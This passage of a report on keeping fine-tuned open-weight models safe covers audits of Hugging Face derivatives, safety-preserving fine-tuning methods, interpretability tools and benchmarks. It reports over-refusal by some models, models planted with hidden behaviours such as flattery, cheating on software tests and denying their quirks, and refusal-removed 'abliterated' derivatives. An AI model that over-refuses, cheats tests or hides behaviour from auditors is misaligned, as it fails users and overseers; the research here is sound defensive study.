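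| **Llama 3.2 1B family** | | | | |
| Meta's base model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO (conversation, content safety) | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (calling software functions) | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct (code) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP (assessing cyber threats) | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Abliterated (refusals removed) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
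| APIGen-FC (calling software functions) | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct (following instructions) | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| Average | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| **Qwen3 1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder (code) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| hh_harmful (harmful-request data) | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 | −5.9 |
| DynaGuard (judging other models' text) | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 | −13.6 |
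| Qwen3-1.7B-FC (using tools) | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
| Average | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |

The average Llama loss of about 5 safety points overstates what a typical derivative loses, because two or three models produce most of it. The eight scores add up to a loss of 39.1 points, and Meta's base model accounts for 17.5 of them. That model never had instruct training, so it had no refusals to lose. Without it, the other seven lose 3.1 points on average.

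The Aegis model probably doesn't belong in the average either. Han and Takahashi measured how much one layer of each model differed from the same layer of the official instruct model. The difference was between 0.9% and 3.8% for five of the derivatives, but 18.3% for Aegis and code-instruct, the same as for Meta's base model. Their makers most likely started from the base model and changed it only slightly. Leaving out all three reduces the average loss to 0.9 points. Four of the remaining models are slightly or moderately worse than the official one, and Vikhr is better.

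On this evidence, the choice of starting model matters more than the later fine-tuning. Djuhera and colleagues found the same with two public telecom models. The developers had continued pretraining on telecom documents, then taught the models to follow instructions without any safety examples. Both models gave unsafe answers to about 78% of the DirectHarm prompts, compared with 12.2% and 6.8% for the official instruct models. People who build on a base model have to supply the safety training themselves. The Aegis model's documentation mentions content safety, and its maker used a safety dataset, yet the model scored nearly as badly as the unmodified base model.

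Fine-tuning for code looks risky even when the starting model is safe. The audit's larger models include two more coding derivatives, bringing the total to four, and all four became less safe. Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder, a Llama 3.1 8B derivative, each lost more than 13 points. This agrees with Alssum and colleagues' laboratory result on code, though four models are too few to be conclusive.

On average, the Qwen derivatives were about as safe as the official model but refused far more harmless prompts. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points on safety and lost 29.7 on over-refusal, so much of its apparent safety may come from refusing anything unusual. DynaGuard is built to judge text, so it handles conversation poorly on any topic. If the audit had measured only safety, both models would have looked like successes.

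The audit's prompt and tests limit what it can establish about Hugging Face as a whole. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling it to refuse unsafe requests. Many people run derivatives without such a prompt, so the audit may understate how unsafe they are in use. The results for deliberately weakened models also suggest this. Abliterated lost only 1.9 points, although its maker had tried to remove its refusals, and a Llama 3.1 8B derivative called Uncensored scored 3.8 points better than the official model. The prompt may have restored some refusals, or the tests may be too crude to detect the difference, especially since safety scores vary with the model that judges the answers.

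Han and Takahashi also chose well-documented models and deliberately included unsafe ones, and they caution that the averages do not estimate the rate of damage across the hub. A random sample, tested with and without a safety prompt, would give a much better estimate. The ability scores for the smallest models deserve little weight because even the official Llama model scored only 16.9 out of 100.

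### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defence is to add some harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the training data. Djuhera and colleagues added 2,500 of these pairs to the largest telecom dataset, where they made up less than 1% of the data. Llama 2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 36.7% to 8.5%, and its accuracy on telecom questions stayed at 38.7%. For the 80-question dataset, adding ten safety examples reduced the rate from 12.9% to 7.5%. General safety examples worked about as well as ones written for telecommunications, so a fine-tuner can use an existing public set.

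Hsiung and colleagues got less consistent results when they made safety examples 3% of the training data. After training on summaries of chat conversations, the model's rate of harmful answers was 2.7% with the safety examples and 29.7% without them. After training on Alpaca, it was 21.7% with them and 32.3% without. The defence largely failed when the model was trained on the 100 list questions. The rate was 60.7% even when the researchers added safety examples equal to 10% of the data, so a fine-tuner who mixes in safety examples still has to test the result.

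Hsiung and colleagues also tested a stronger version that ties the refusals to a secret trigger text, which the operator adds to every conversation. It reduced the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca to 3.7%. This suits a company that runs the model itself, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the trigger out.

### Reminding the model of what it knew

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to teach a model new tasks without erasing old ones. Alssum and colleagues adapted several of its methods by treating safety as the old task. One of the most reliable, Dark Experience Replay or DER, stores a few harmful prompts together with the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, it minimises

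error on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²,

where λ sets how strongly the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. The stored scores carry more information than a written refusal because they also record which other answers the safe model considered.

A-GEM, another method, checks whether each training step would increase the model's error on the stored safety examples. If it would, A-GEM removes the part of the step that conflicts with those examples and keeps the rest. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples. It penalises the model when its internal response to the new data moves away from the safe model's response. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) estimates how important each parameter is for safety and makes the important ones harder to change.

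The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after training on harmless data. The columns for harmful prompts give the percentage that the model answered.

| Method | Maths: harmful | Maths: accuracy | Code: harmful | Code: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
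| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

DER and A-GEM removed almost all of the damage to safety but lowered the model's maths accuracy by two to three points. That is a tenth of its correct answers, a significant loss for someone fine-tuning a maths tutor. EWC failed to preserve safety in the maths model and ruined the coding model, so protecting important parameters is less useful than it sounds.

Defences can also make a model refuse too many harmless prompts. Alssum and colleagues measured this in runs where a tenth of the training data was harmful. After maths training, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. LwF refused only 3.0%, but its protection collapsed once a fifth of the data was harmful. A company that controls its own data might therefore prefer LwF, while a service that trains on whatever customers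 upload would be safer with DER. Djuhera and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, so their defences may also cause it.

### Constraining or correcting the changes

Other defences limit which changes fine-tuning can make. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* builds on the idea that refusals depend on how an answer begins. It proposes a training objective that keeps the model's predictions for the first few tokens close to their original values and lets its predictions for later tokens change more freely.

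SafeLoRA works on a finished adapter. It subtracts the weights of the official base model from those of the official instruct model and treats the difference as a map of where safety training made its changes. If the adapter changes a layer in a way that departs too far from this map, SafeLoRA removes the departing part. SafeMERGE uses the same test but blends the suspect layer with one from an adapter trained on safety examples:

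new change = α × task adapter + (1 − α) × safe adapter.

Djuhera and colleagues got good results with α set to 0.7, which keeps most of what the model learned for its task. For Llama 2 and the largest telecom dataset, SafeLoRA reduced unsafe answers from 36.7% to 10.2% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. SafeMERGE reduced unsafe answers to 6.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Neither method requires repeating the original training run, but both need the official base and instruct weights and some experimentation with settings, and SafeMERGE also needs the second adapter.

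SafeLoRA did much worse when Alssum and colleagues put harmful examples in the training data. Its models still answered 24.4% to 72.4% of harmful prompts, depending on the task. The map may also be less accurate than the method assumes. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability.

Wang and colleagues score each example before fine-tuning by how far one training step on it would move the model towards an unsafe reference version and away from a safe one. In principle, a fine-tuner could then drop the riskiest examples, including harmless-looking ones that an ordinary content filter would pass. The method requires training both reference versions first and then calculating a separate update for every example, which is a lot of work for a hobbyist.

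### A patch for a finished model

Someone who downloads another person's derivative usually has neither its training data nor the budget to retrain it. Han and Takahashi designed their patch for this situation. It is a small adapter, computed once from an official instruct model, that strengthens refusals in any derivative of that model. Computing it takes a minute or two on a single graphics processor, and users can load or remove it like any other adapter. The table gives the average change in points after patching, and a minus sign again means a worse result.

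| Derivatives of | Safety | Over-refusal | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.5 | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | −4.4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | +5.6 | −7.6 | −2.5 |

The patch improved average safety in every model family, but it also made every family refuse more harmless prompts, and this increase was greater in the larger models. Three of the Llama 3.2 1B derivatives were worse overall with the patch than without it. RESTA, an older method that adds a correction to all the weights, raised safety by 5.9 points on the same Llama derivatives and slightly reduced over-refusal, but lowered ability by half a point. RESTA may be the better choice for a chatbot that has to stay useful.

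The safety gains are uncertain. Han and Takahashi computed and tested the patch with different prompts from the same benchmarks, so it may do less well on unfamiliar requests. Two of the three judging models, each used alone, also show no gain for Llama 3.2 1B. Han and Takahashi recommend testing a model with and without the patch before releasing the model. The same technique could weaken refusals, so they plan to publish the patches in stages after a review for misuse.

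### What the training software offers

Most fine-tuners use libraries such as Hugging Face's TRL, Axolotl, Unsloth or LLaMA-Factory instead of writing their own training code. They supply a model and a dataset, and the library runs the training. A safety check switched on by default in one of these libraries would reach people who have never read a paper about refusals. It is unclear whether any of the four includes such a check, either by default or as an option.

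In the telecom study, Djuhera and colleagues trained their models with LLaMA-Factory, and the ordinary training runs did nothing to prevent the loss of safety. The researchers chose the safety examples, ran the harmful prompts and applied the repairs themselves. But mixing in safety examples only requires changing the dataset, so a library could offer it without altering how it trains models.

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune as a separate library for this work. They count more than thirty published methods for repairing a model's safety training. The inventors of most of these methods tested them on their own models with their own measures, so a fine-tuner whose model needs repair has little basis for choosing between them. SafeTune includes many of these methods, and by default it runs seven safety benchmarks. It also tests the model's abilities. One of the seven benchmarks comes with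 a set of harmless prompts to check for over-refusal.

In SafeTune's guide, the choice of method also depends on which models and data the fine-tuner still has. Repairing the weights takes seconds but requires the official models for comparison. Protecting the model during training requires the original dataset, takes hours and replaces the usual training program. Unlearning requires examples of what the model should stop doing. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity as it generates text, works on any model but produces no repaired weights to publish, so people who download the fine-tuned model from a hub would not get the protection.

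Anyone can read and run the code, which removes much of the technical work. But a fine-tuner has to know that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals before looking for a library that repairs them, and someone who sees only a rising score on the intended task has no reason to look.

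## Looking inside a model with open interpretability tools

A fine-tuner who tests a model with harmful questions learns only how it answers those questions. Interpretability researchers study the computation that produces the answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes their aim as finding out what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. If they succeed, they could find a hidden bias or a planted behaviour that no test question triggered.

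Looking inside a model requires its weights. As a model reads a sentence, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer. People who use a model through a website see only its output. Someone who has downloaded the weights can record the activations at any layer, change them and see how the answer changes. If the model is fully open and comes with snapshots from its training, they can also study how its inner workings developed.

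### What Pythia's checkpoints let researchers ask

EleutherAI built its Pythia models for interpretability research. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models come in eight sizes, each trained once on the Pile and once on a copy of it without near-duplicate documents. The researchers saved 154 checkpoints, or snapshots, of each model: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. They also published a tool that reconstructs exactly which text the models were trained on at each step.

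Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when a model learned something, or to rerun part of its training with a change. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of training after making most of the pronouns in that text feminine instead of masculine, and the models showed less gender bias on a test designed to measure it. They also compared how often a term appeared in the training data with how well the models did on tasks involving it. The two were linked only after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, and mostly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

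They also asked whether a model is more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. They expected so but found no effect. Later studies with better methods showed that their expectation was right, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*. The first result would have misled developers who used it to decide when in training to include sensitive data.

The 2026 paper also describes research that used training history to test claims about finished models. Some neurons (single numbers in a layer's activations) respond to only one category of output, which makes them look easy to interpret. They turned out to be left over from early training and made the model perform worse. Another study followed circuits, groups of components that carry out a task together, across checkpoints and model sizes. The general mechanism stayed the same, but the neurons involved kept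 changing. Fine-tuning could change them again, so a finding about one neuron in an official model may not hold for versions fine-tuned from it.

Pythia is less useful for studying refusals. Its models had no safety training, their training data was mostly English, and even the largest is small by current standards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpreting activations one neuron at a time, by looking at the text that makes each neuron most active, often fails because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated subjects. One explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons. It may therefore represent concepts as overlapping directions, each a particular combination of many neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models.

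A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to recover these directions, which researchers call features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is an early application to language models. An SAE takes the activations h from one place in the model and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = W_dec z

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The result, ĥ, is an attempt to rebuild h from the active features. Training adjusts both matrices and b to minimise

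loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

averaged over many tokens. The first term measures the error in the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the SAE could rebuild h from a large mixture of features that meant nothing individually.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the SAE has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The model produces h = (1.2, 1.6). If the rows of W_enc are the same three directions and b = (−1.7, −1.7, −0.05), then

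W_enc h + b = (1.2 − 1.7, 1.6 − 1.7, 2.0 − 0.05) = (−0.5, −0.1, 1.95).

ReLU turns this into z = (0, 0, 1.95), so only the third feature is active, and ĥ = 1.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.17, 1.56). The table compares this reconstruction of h with two others, using λ = 0.1.

| Active features, z | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6, 0) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (0, 0, 2.00) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
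| (0, 0, 1.95) | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The first two rows both rebuild h perfectly, but the loss is lower with one feature than with two. The third row has the lowest loss even though its reconstruction is slightly wrong, because smaller values also reduce the penalty. Researchers call this effect shrinkage, and several newer designs avoid it. A top-k SAE, for example, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest values in z. Training with the penalty usually also fixes every direction's length at 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve the penalty by halving all the values in z and doubling the length of the directions, without making the features any sparser.

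### Describing and scoring the features

An SAE doesn't provide descriptions of the directions it finds, and a large SAE can have millions of them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open-source program from EleutherAI that uses a language model to write these descriptions. They tested it on SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

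The program first records where each feature is active. The researchers ran 10 million tokens of web text through each model in passages of 256 tokens. Fewer than 60 features were active on any one token. In an SAE with 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never became active, so there was nothing to base a description on. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never became active. Someone inspecting a medical chatbot would therefore do better to record activations on medical conversations than on general web pages.

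For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct then reads 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked and writes a description of what they have in common. When the researchers used only passages that activated the feature most strongly, the descriptions were concise but didn't cover weaker activations. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths gave broader descriptions, which were sometimes too vague.

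The last step is to score the description. A language model receives the description and a set of passages, some of which activate the feature. In a test called detection, it picks out the passages that do. In another, called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. If it correctly classifies 90 of 100 activating passages and 80 of 100 others, the description scores 0.85. Guessing would score about 0.5.

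One feature in the study has the description "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", which scored 0.95 and 0.88. Another description, covering nouns for people, places, ideas and concepts, would fit almost any sentence. It scored 0.68 and 0.56.

The older scoring method, simulation, has a language model predict how active the feature is on every token, then measures how well the predictions match the real activations. It takes a lot of compute and scores overly broad descriptions too highly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every "stop" still gets a high score. Detection can have the same problem, because randomly chosen passages rarely contain "stop" and so rarely expose the mistake.

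Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. The table shows how closely each method's scores agreed with those ratings, where 1 means identical rankings, and what each method costs with 100 passages per feature. The embedding method uses a small model to measure how similar a description is to each passage. The other methods' costs are for Llama 70B.

| Scoring method | Cost per 100,000 features | Agreement with people |
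|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Simulation, cheaper version | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing and detection did about as well as simulation at less than a fifth of the cost. With only 81 descriptions, the differences between the top three could be due to chance.

Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. The researchers found one that made Gemma write words related to reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple pattern. For these features, the program increases the feature's activity while the model writes, then measures whether the text makes the description easier to guess.

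### What it costs and how far to trust it

In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that describing and scoring 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Much of the saving comes from the scoring. With Claude, scoring a million features cost $96,000 by simulation but $2,540 by detection or fuzzing.

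The $1,300 figure seems to cover only one round of scoring per feature, with five passages. At the prices in the table, scoring 1.5 million features by both fuzzing and detection with 100 passages each would cost about $19,000. That is still less than a tenth of the older figure, but few hobbyists would spend that much to check a fine-tune.

A good score doesn't prove that the description is right. When EleutherAI had a language model write new sentences from the descriptions, the sentences for a significant fraction of the descriptions did not activate the feature. The 2026 paper by Biderman and colleagues cites two more serious problems. SAEs produce plausible features even for an untrained model with random weights, and two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points can learn different features. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the model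 uses the concept. Changing the feature and observing the effect on the output is a better test.

Newer methods may make the descriptions easier to produce. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues insert a feature's direction into a language model trained to describe such directions, so they don't need to collect passages. The method also worked on features that were not in the training data.

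### What the shared software does

TransformerLens, a free Python library, lets users load a model and record its activations in a few lines of code. It supports more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. In earlier versions, the developers had to fit every new architecture into a single design, which made adding models the library's biggest problem. Version 3.0 changed this, and the maintainer is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft the code for new architectures.

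SAELens is a library for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and loading published ones. NNsight lets users read and change the activations inside an ordinary model written in PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks. NDIF, a US research service, runs NNsight experiments on its computers, so researchers can study models too large for their own hardware.

Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features without writing code. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains how to read each feature's page, which highlights the tokens that activate the feature, lists the words the feature makes more or less likely, and charts how strong its activations are. The page for one GPT-2 feature has two descriptions by different language models, "phrases related to expensive or costly items or actions" and "references to high costs or expenses". Users can also steer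 a model on Neuronpedia and download the site's data.

Barez and colleagues list public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, among other models. Someone who fine-tunes one of these models can start with the existing features and their descriptions. But an SAE trained on the official model may fit a fine-tuned version less well, and it has no feature for a concept the model learned only during fine-tuning.

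EleutherAI's Bergson library traces a model's behaviour back to its training data. For each training example, it calculates the gradient, which shows how a training step on that example would change the parameters. It then compares this with the gradient for the behaviour being traced. If the two point in similar directions, the example probably pushed the model towards that behaviour. EleutherAI's *Bergson Documentation* explains how to store the gradients in an index and search it. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) say in *Bergson* that the library includes the first open-source versions of three leading attribution methods.

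Bergson could help a fine-tuner whose model has stopped refusing harmful requests after training on harmless data. With a few thousand examples, the fine-tuner could search for those that contributed most to the change and try training without them. Bergson's known uses are in research. For example, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* used it on OLMo 3 to study which training data supports particular abilities.

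### Can the tools find hidden behaviour?

Researchers test interpretability tools by training a model to behave in an unusual way and seeing whether an investigator who hasn't been told about the behavior can discover it. In an early test where SAEs were among the tools available, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, but later tests have been less encouraging.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

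With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective added tool had another language model write many opening texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the target's activations. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model. One attempt to steer the models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to things they had not been trained to do.

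SAEs did help in individual cases. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 of 16 without, although two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16. In another case, an SAE correctly pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed that the model was cheating on software tests. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the clue.

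The results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Some versions were still much easier to detect than others. SAEs gave so little valid information that the researchers left them out of the main results.

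The activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, did better. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by training on another model's answers. The lower rate is a concern for fine-tuners, who often use training data written by other models.

The tools worked best when researchers could compare the altered model with the original. Szablewski and colleagues regard this as a limitation, because the developer of a new frontier model often has no suitable original. Fine-tuners usually have one, since they can download the official model. Comparing the two models' activations is therefore a more promising use of these tools than examining the altered model alone, although it also missed many of the quirks.

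### Behaviour that nobody planted

Fine-tuners are more likely to face unexpected behaviour that arose by accident. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, 26 of 30 answers from Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the range of numbers a piece of code could produce. When the researchers renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

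They collected many cases like this and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Sometimes Claude could also use an SAE, an activation oracle or a third tool that describes activations in words. None of these tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with models from OpenAI and Google. The tools sometimes supplied useful information but misled the predictor about as often. The predictor couldn't change activations, so interpretability methods that change them might still help.

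The researchers found the causes by changing the prompts and counting the results. An AI agent did this for about $1 to $2 per behaviour, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. For a fine-tuner who wants to know why a chatbot keeps making a particular mistake, changing prompts and counting results is a better place to start than an SAE, and it requires no knowledge of interpretability.

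### Simpler probes

When the investigator already knows what to look for, a linear probe may be enough. It calculates a single score,

score = w · h + b,

where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the number b. A probe for deception, for instance, learns to give higher scores to activations from dishonest answers than to those from honest ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes trained on SAE features. On most datasets, the SAE features did no better or slightly worse, so the extra work of training an SAE brought little benefit. An SAE can still suggest a problem that nobody has thought to label, which a probe cannot.

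*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model does not put into words. But Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that deception probes also flag honest answers and can respond to accidental patterns in their training data. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. Their best general-purpose probe raised AUC by 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but they chose those probes after seeing the results. A fine-tuner would do better to train a probe for one specific concern and measure its false positive rate on ordinary conversations.

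### What fine-tuners gain

Researchers ran all these tests, mostly on models they had altered themselves, and did not measure how many fine-tuners use the tools before publishing a model. The results give ordinary fine-tuners little reason to train an SAE for a safety check, because varied prompts require fewer resources and found more of the planted behaviours. Interpretability tools make more sense for a team that can compare a derivative with the original model, or that wants to monitor a specific risk and has labelled examples of it.

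Fine-tuners may benefit more from interpretability research when someone else turns it into a product. Rathi and Radford used an interpretability tool to label the data for their token filter, and a developer could apply such a filter without knowing how an SAE works. People have used findings about how models refuse requests both to strengthen safeguards, as in Han and Takahashi's patch, and to remove them.

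## Testing a model with shared benchmarks and public red-teaming

Fine-tuners can also test a model by looking only at its outputs. The simplest way is to compare the fine-tuned model's score with the original's on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks cover only the problems their makers thought of, so public red-teaming events invite outsiders to look for others.

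### How the evaluation harness marks an answer

A program cannot reliably recognise that "CO2" and "carbon dioxide" are the same answer without using a language model, which is the kind of system being tested. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three years of developing EleutherAI's Evaluation Harness (lm-eval), calls this the "Key Problem" of evaluation. People can recognise such matches, but human marking is slow and expensive, and language models make mistakes as judges. Many of the harness's tests avoid the problem by giving each question a fixed list of possible answers.

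On these tests, the model does not have to write anything. The harness gives it the question x and calculates how probable each answer a would be as the next piece of text. An answer may have several tokens, so the harness adds up their log-probabilities:

log P(a | x) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + …

The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. Suppose the question is "Which gas do plants take from the air to make sugar?" and a small model produces these values:

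| Answer | Probability | Log-probability | Length in bytes | Log-probability per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 0.20 | −1.61 | 6 | −0.27 |
| carbon dioxide | 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.18 | −1.71 | 14 | −0.12 |
| nitrogen | 0.04 | −3.22 | 8 | −0.40 |
| helium | 0.01 | −4.61 | 6 | −0.77 |

The model wrongly chooses oxygen when the harness ranks answers by total log-probability. "Carbon dioxide" is at a disadvantage because it has two tokens, and every extra token lowers the total. To correct for this, the harness can divide each total by the answer's length in bytes (one per letter or space in plain English), and the same model then correctly chooses carbon dioxide. Another option subtracts the log-probability that the answer would have without the question, so that an answer doesn't score higher just because its words are common.

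For other tests, the model writes its answer. The harness searches the text for a pattern, such as a number after the words "the answer is", and compares it with the correct answer. A correct answer phrased in an unexpected way can be marked wrong. Generated answers are closer to what users of a chatbot see, but comparing probabilities works better for small models and base models. Many commercial services hide the probabilities, but anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can calculate them, so outsiders can run tests on open models that they cannot run on many closed ones.

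### Why copied scores mislead

In the example above, the model saw only the question. Another common format also shows the model the answers, labeled A to D, and compares the probabilities of the letters. Biderman and colleagues tried both formats on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions. Mistral 7B scored 50.1% without the list of answers and 72.4% with it. EleutherAI's own GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, which is about chance. On the easier questions from the same benchmark, its score fell from 72.4% to 26.5%. The researchers read its output and found that it was failing to follow the lettered format.

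If a fine-tuner copies the original model's score from a technical report and tests the derivative in another format, the two scores could therefore differ greatly for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning. MMLU's subjects also differ in size, so averaging over subjects instead of questions shifts the result by several percentage points. Biderman and colleagues advise against copying scores and recommend publishing the exact prompts, code and model outputs. The harness makes this fairly easy, because a short configuration file and a version number specify a test. It can also save every answer, so the fine-tuner can check whether a low score comes from missing knowledge or a formatting problem.

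### Who uses the harness, and for what

The harness is popular by the standards of research software. PyPI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, its page on the Python package index, lists more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of variants, and names Nvidia and Cohere among dozens of organisations that use it internally. Hundreds of papers have used it, and Hugging Face used it to build the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Star History's *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* recorded 12,200 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub in April 2026. The harness can test LoRA adapters and compressed models, which suits people who make derivatives. But stars and papers do not measure how many fine-tuners run it before publishing a model.

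Most of the visible use of the harness is to measure ability. The example commands on the PyPI page run tests such as HellaSwag, ARC, MMLU and the maths test GSM8K, none of which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. The best evidence that ordinary fine-tuners cared about the scores is that some of them gamed the leaderboard. Biderman and colleagues report that people trained models to match its answer format, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness, instead of improving the skills it was meant to measure.

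EleutherAI has strong opinions about how to run a test but deliberately leaves the choice of benchmark to the user. This probably helped the harness spread, since a company and a safety researcher can use the same program for different purposes. It also means a fine-tuner who follows the examples will learn whether a model has become better at maths but may never think to test its refusals.

Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers is also a poor way to test refusals. It can show whether a model has learned a dangerous fact, as in the WMDP test from the Deep Ignorance experiments, but not whether the model would provide that fact when asked. Testing that requires the model to write an answer and a person or another model to judge it.

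### What safety suites measure

Most open safety suites measure harmful compliance:

harmful compliance = harmful requests fulfilled ÷ harmful requests tested.

SORRY-Bench contains 440 requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The categories cover hate speech, help with crimes, other inappropriate topics, and advice that requires a qualified professional. HarmBench and AILuminate also cover many kinds of harm, while MedSafetyBench covers only medical requests.

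A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of these tests and be useless. Suites such as XSTest therefore measure the opposite mistake:

over-refusal = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests tested.

The harmless requests often sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A fine-tuner needs results on both harmful and harmless requests, because a model can look safer just by refusing more of everything. Some of the Qwen derivatives in Han and Takahashi's audit may have done this.

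Both rates record only whether a model refused, which hides differences in how harmful the answers are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes two fine-tuned models that agreed to write political insults. One produced a mild remark about the economy and the other a list of abusive remarks, but SORRY-Bench counted both as failures. The researchers recommend also scoring how harmful each answer is, although this is harder to automate for most subjects than for hate speech.

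A good benchmark score also does not guarantee good behaviour in use. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which models that did well on bias benchmarks still showed strong biases in realistic settings such as medicine.

### How much a safety score varies by chance

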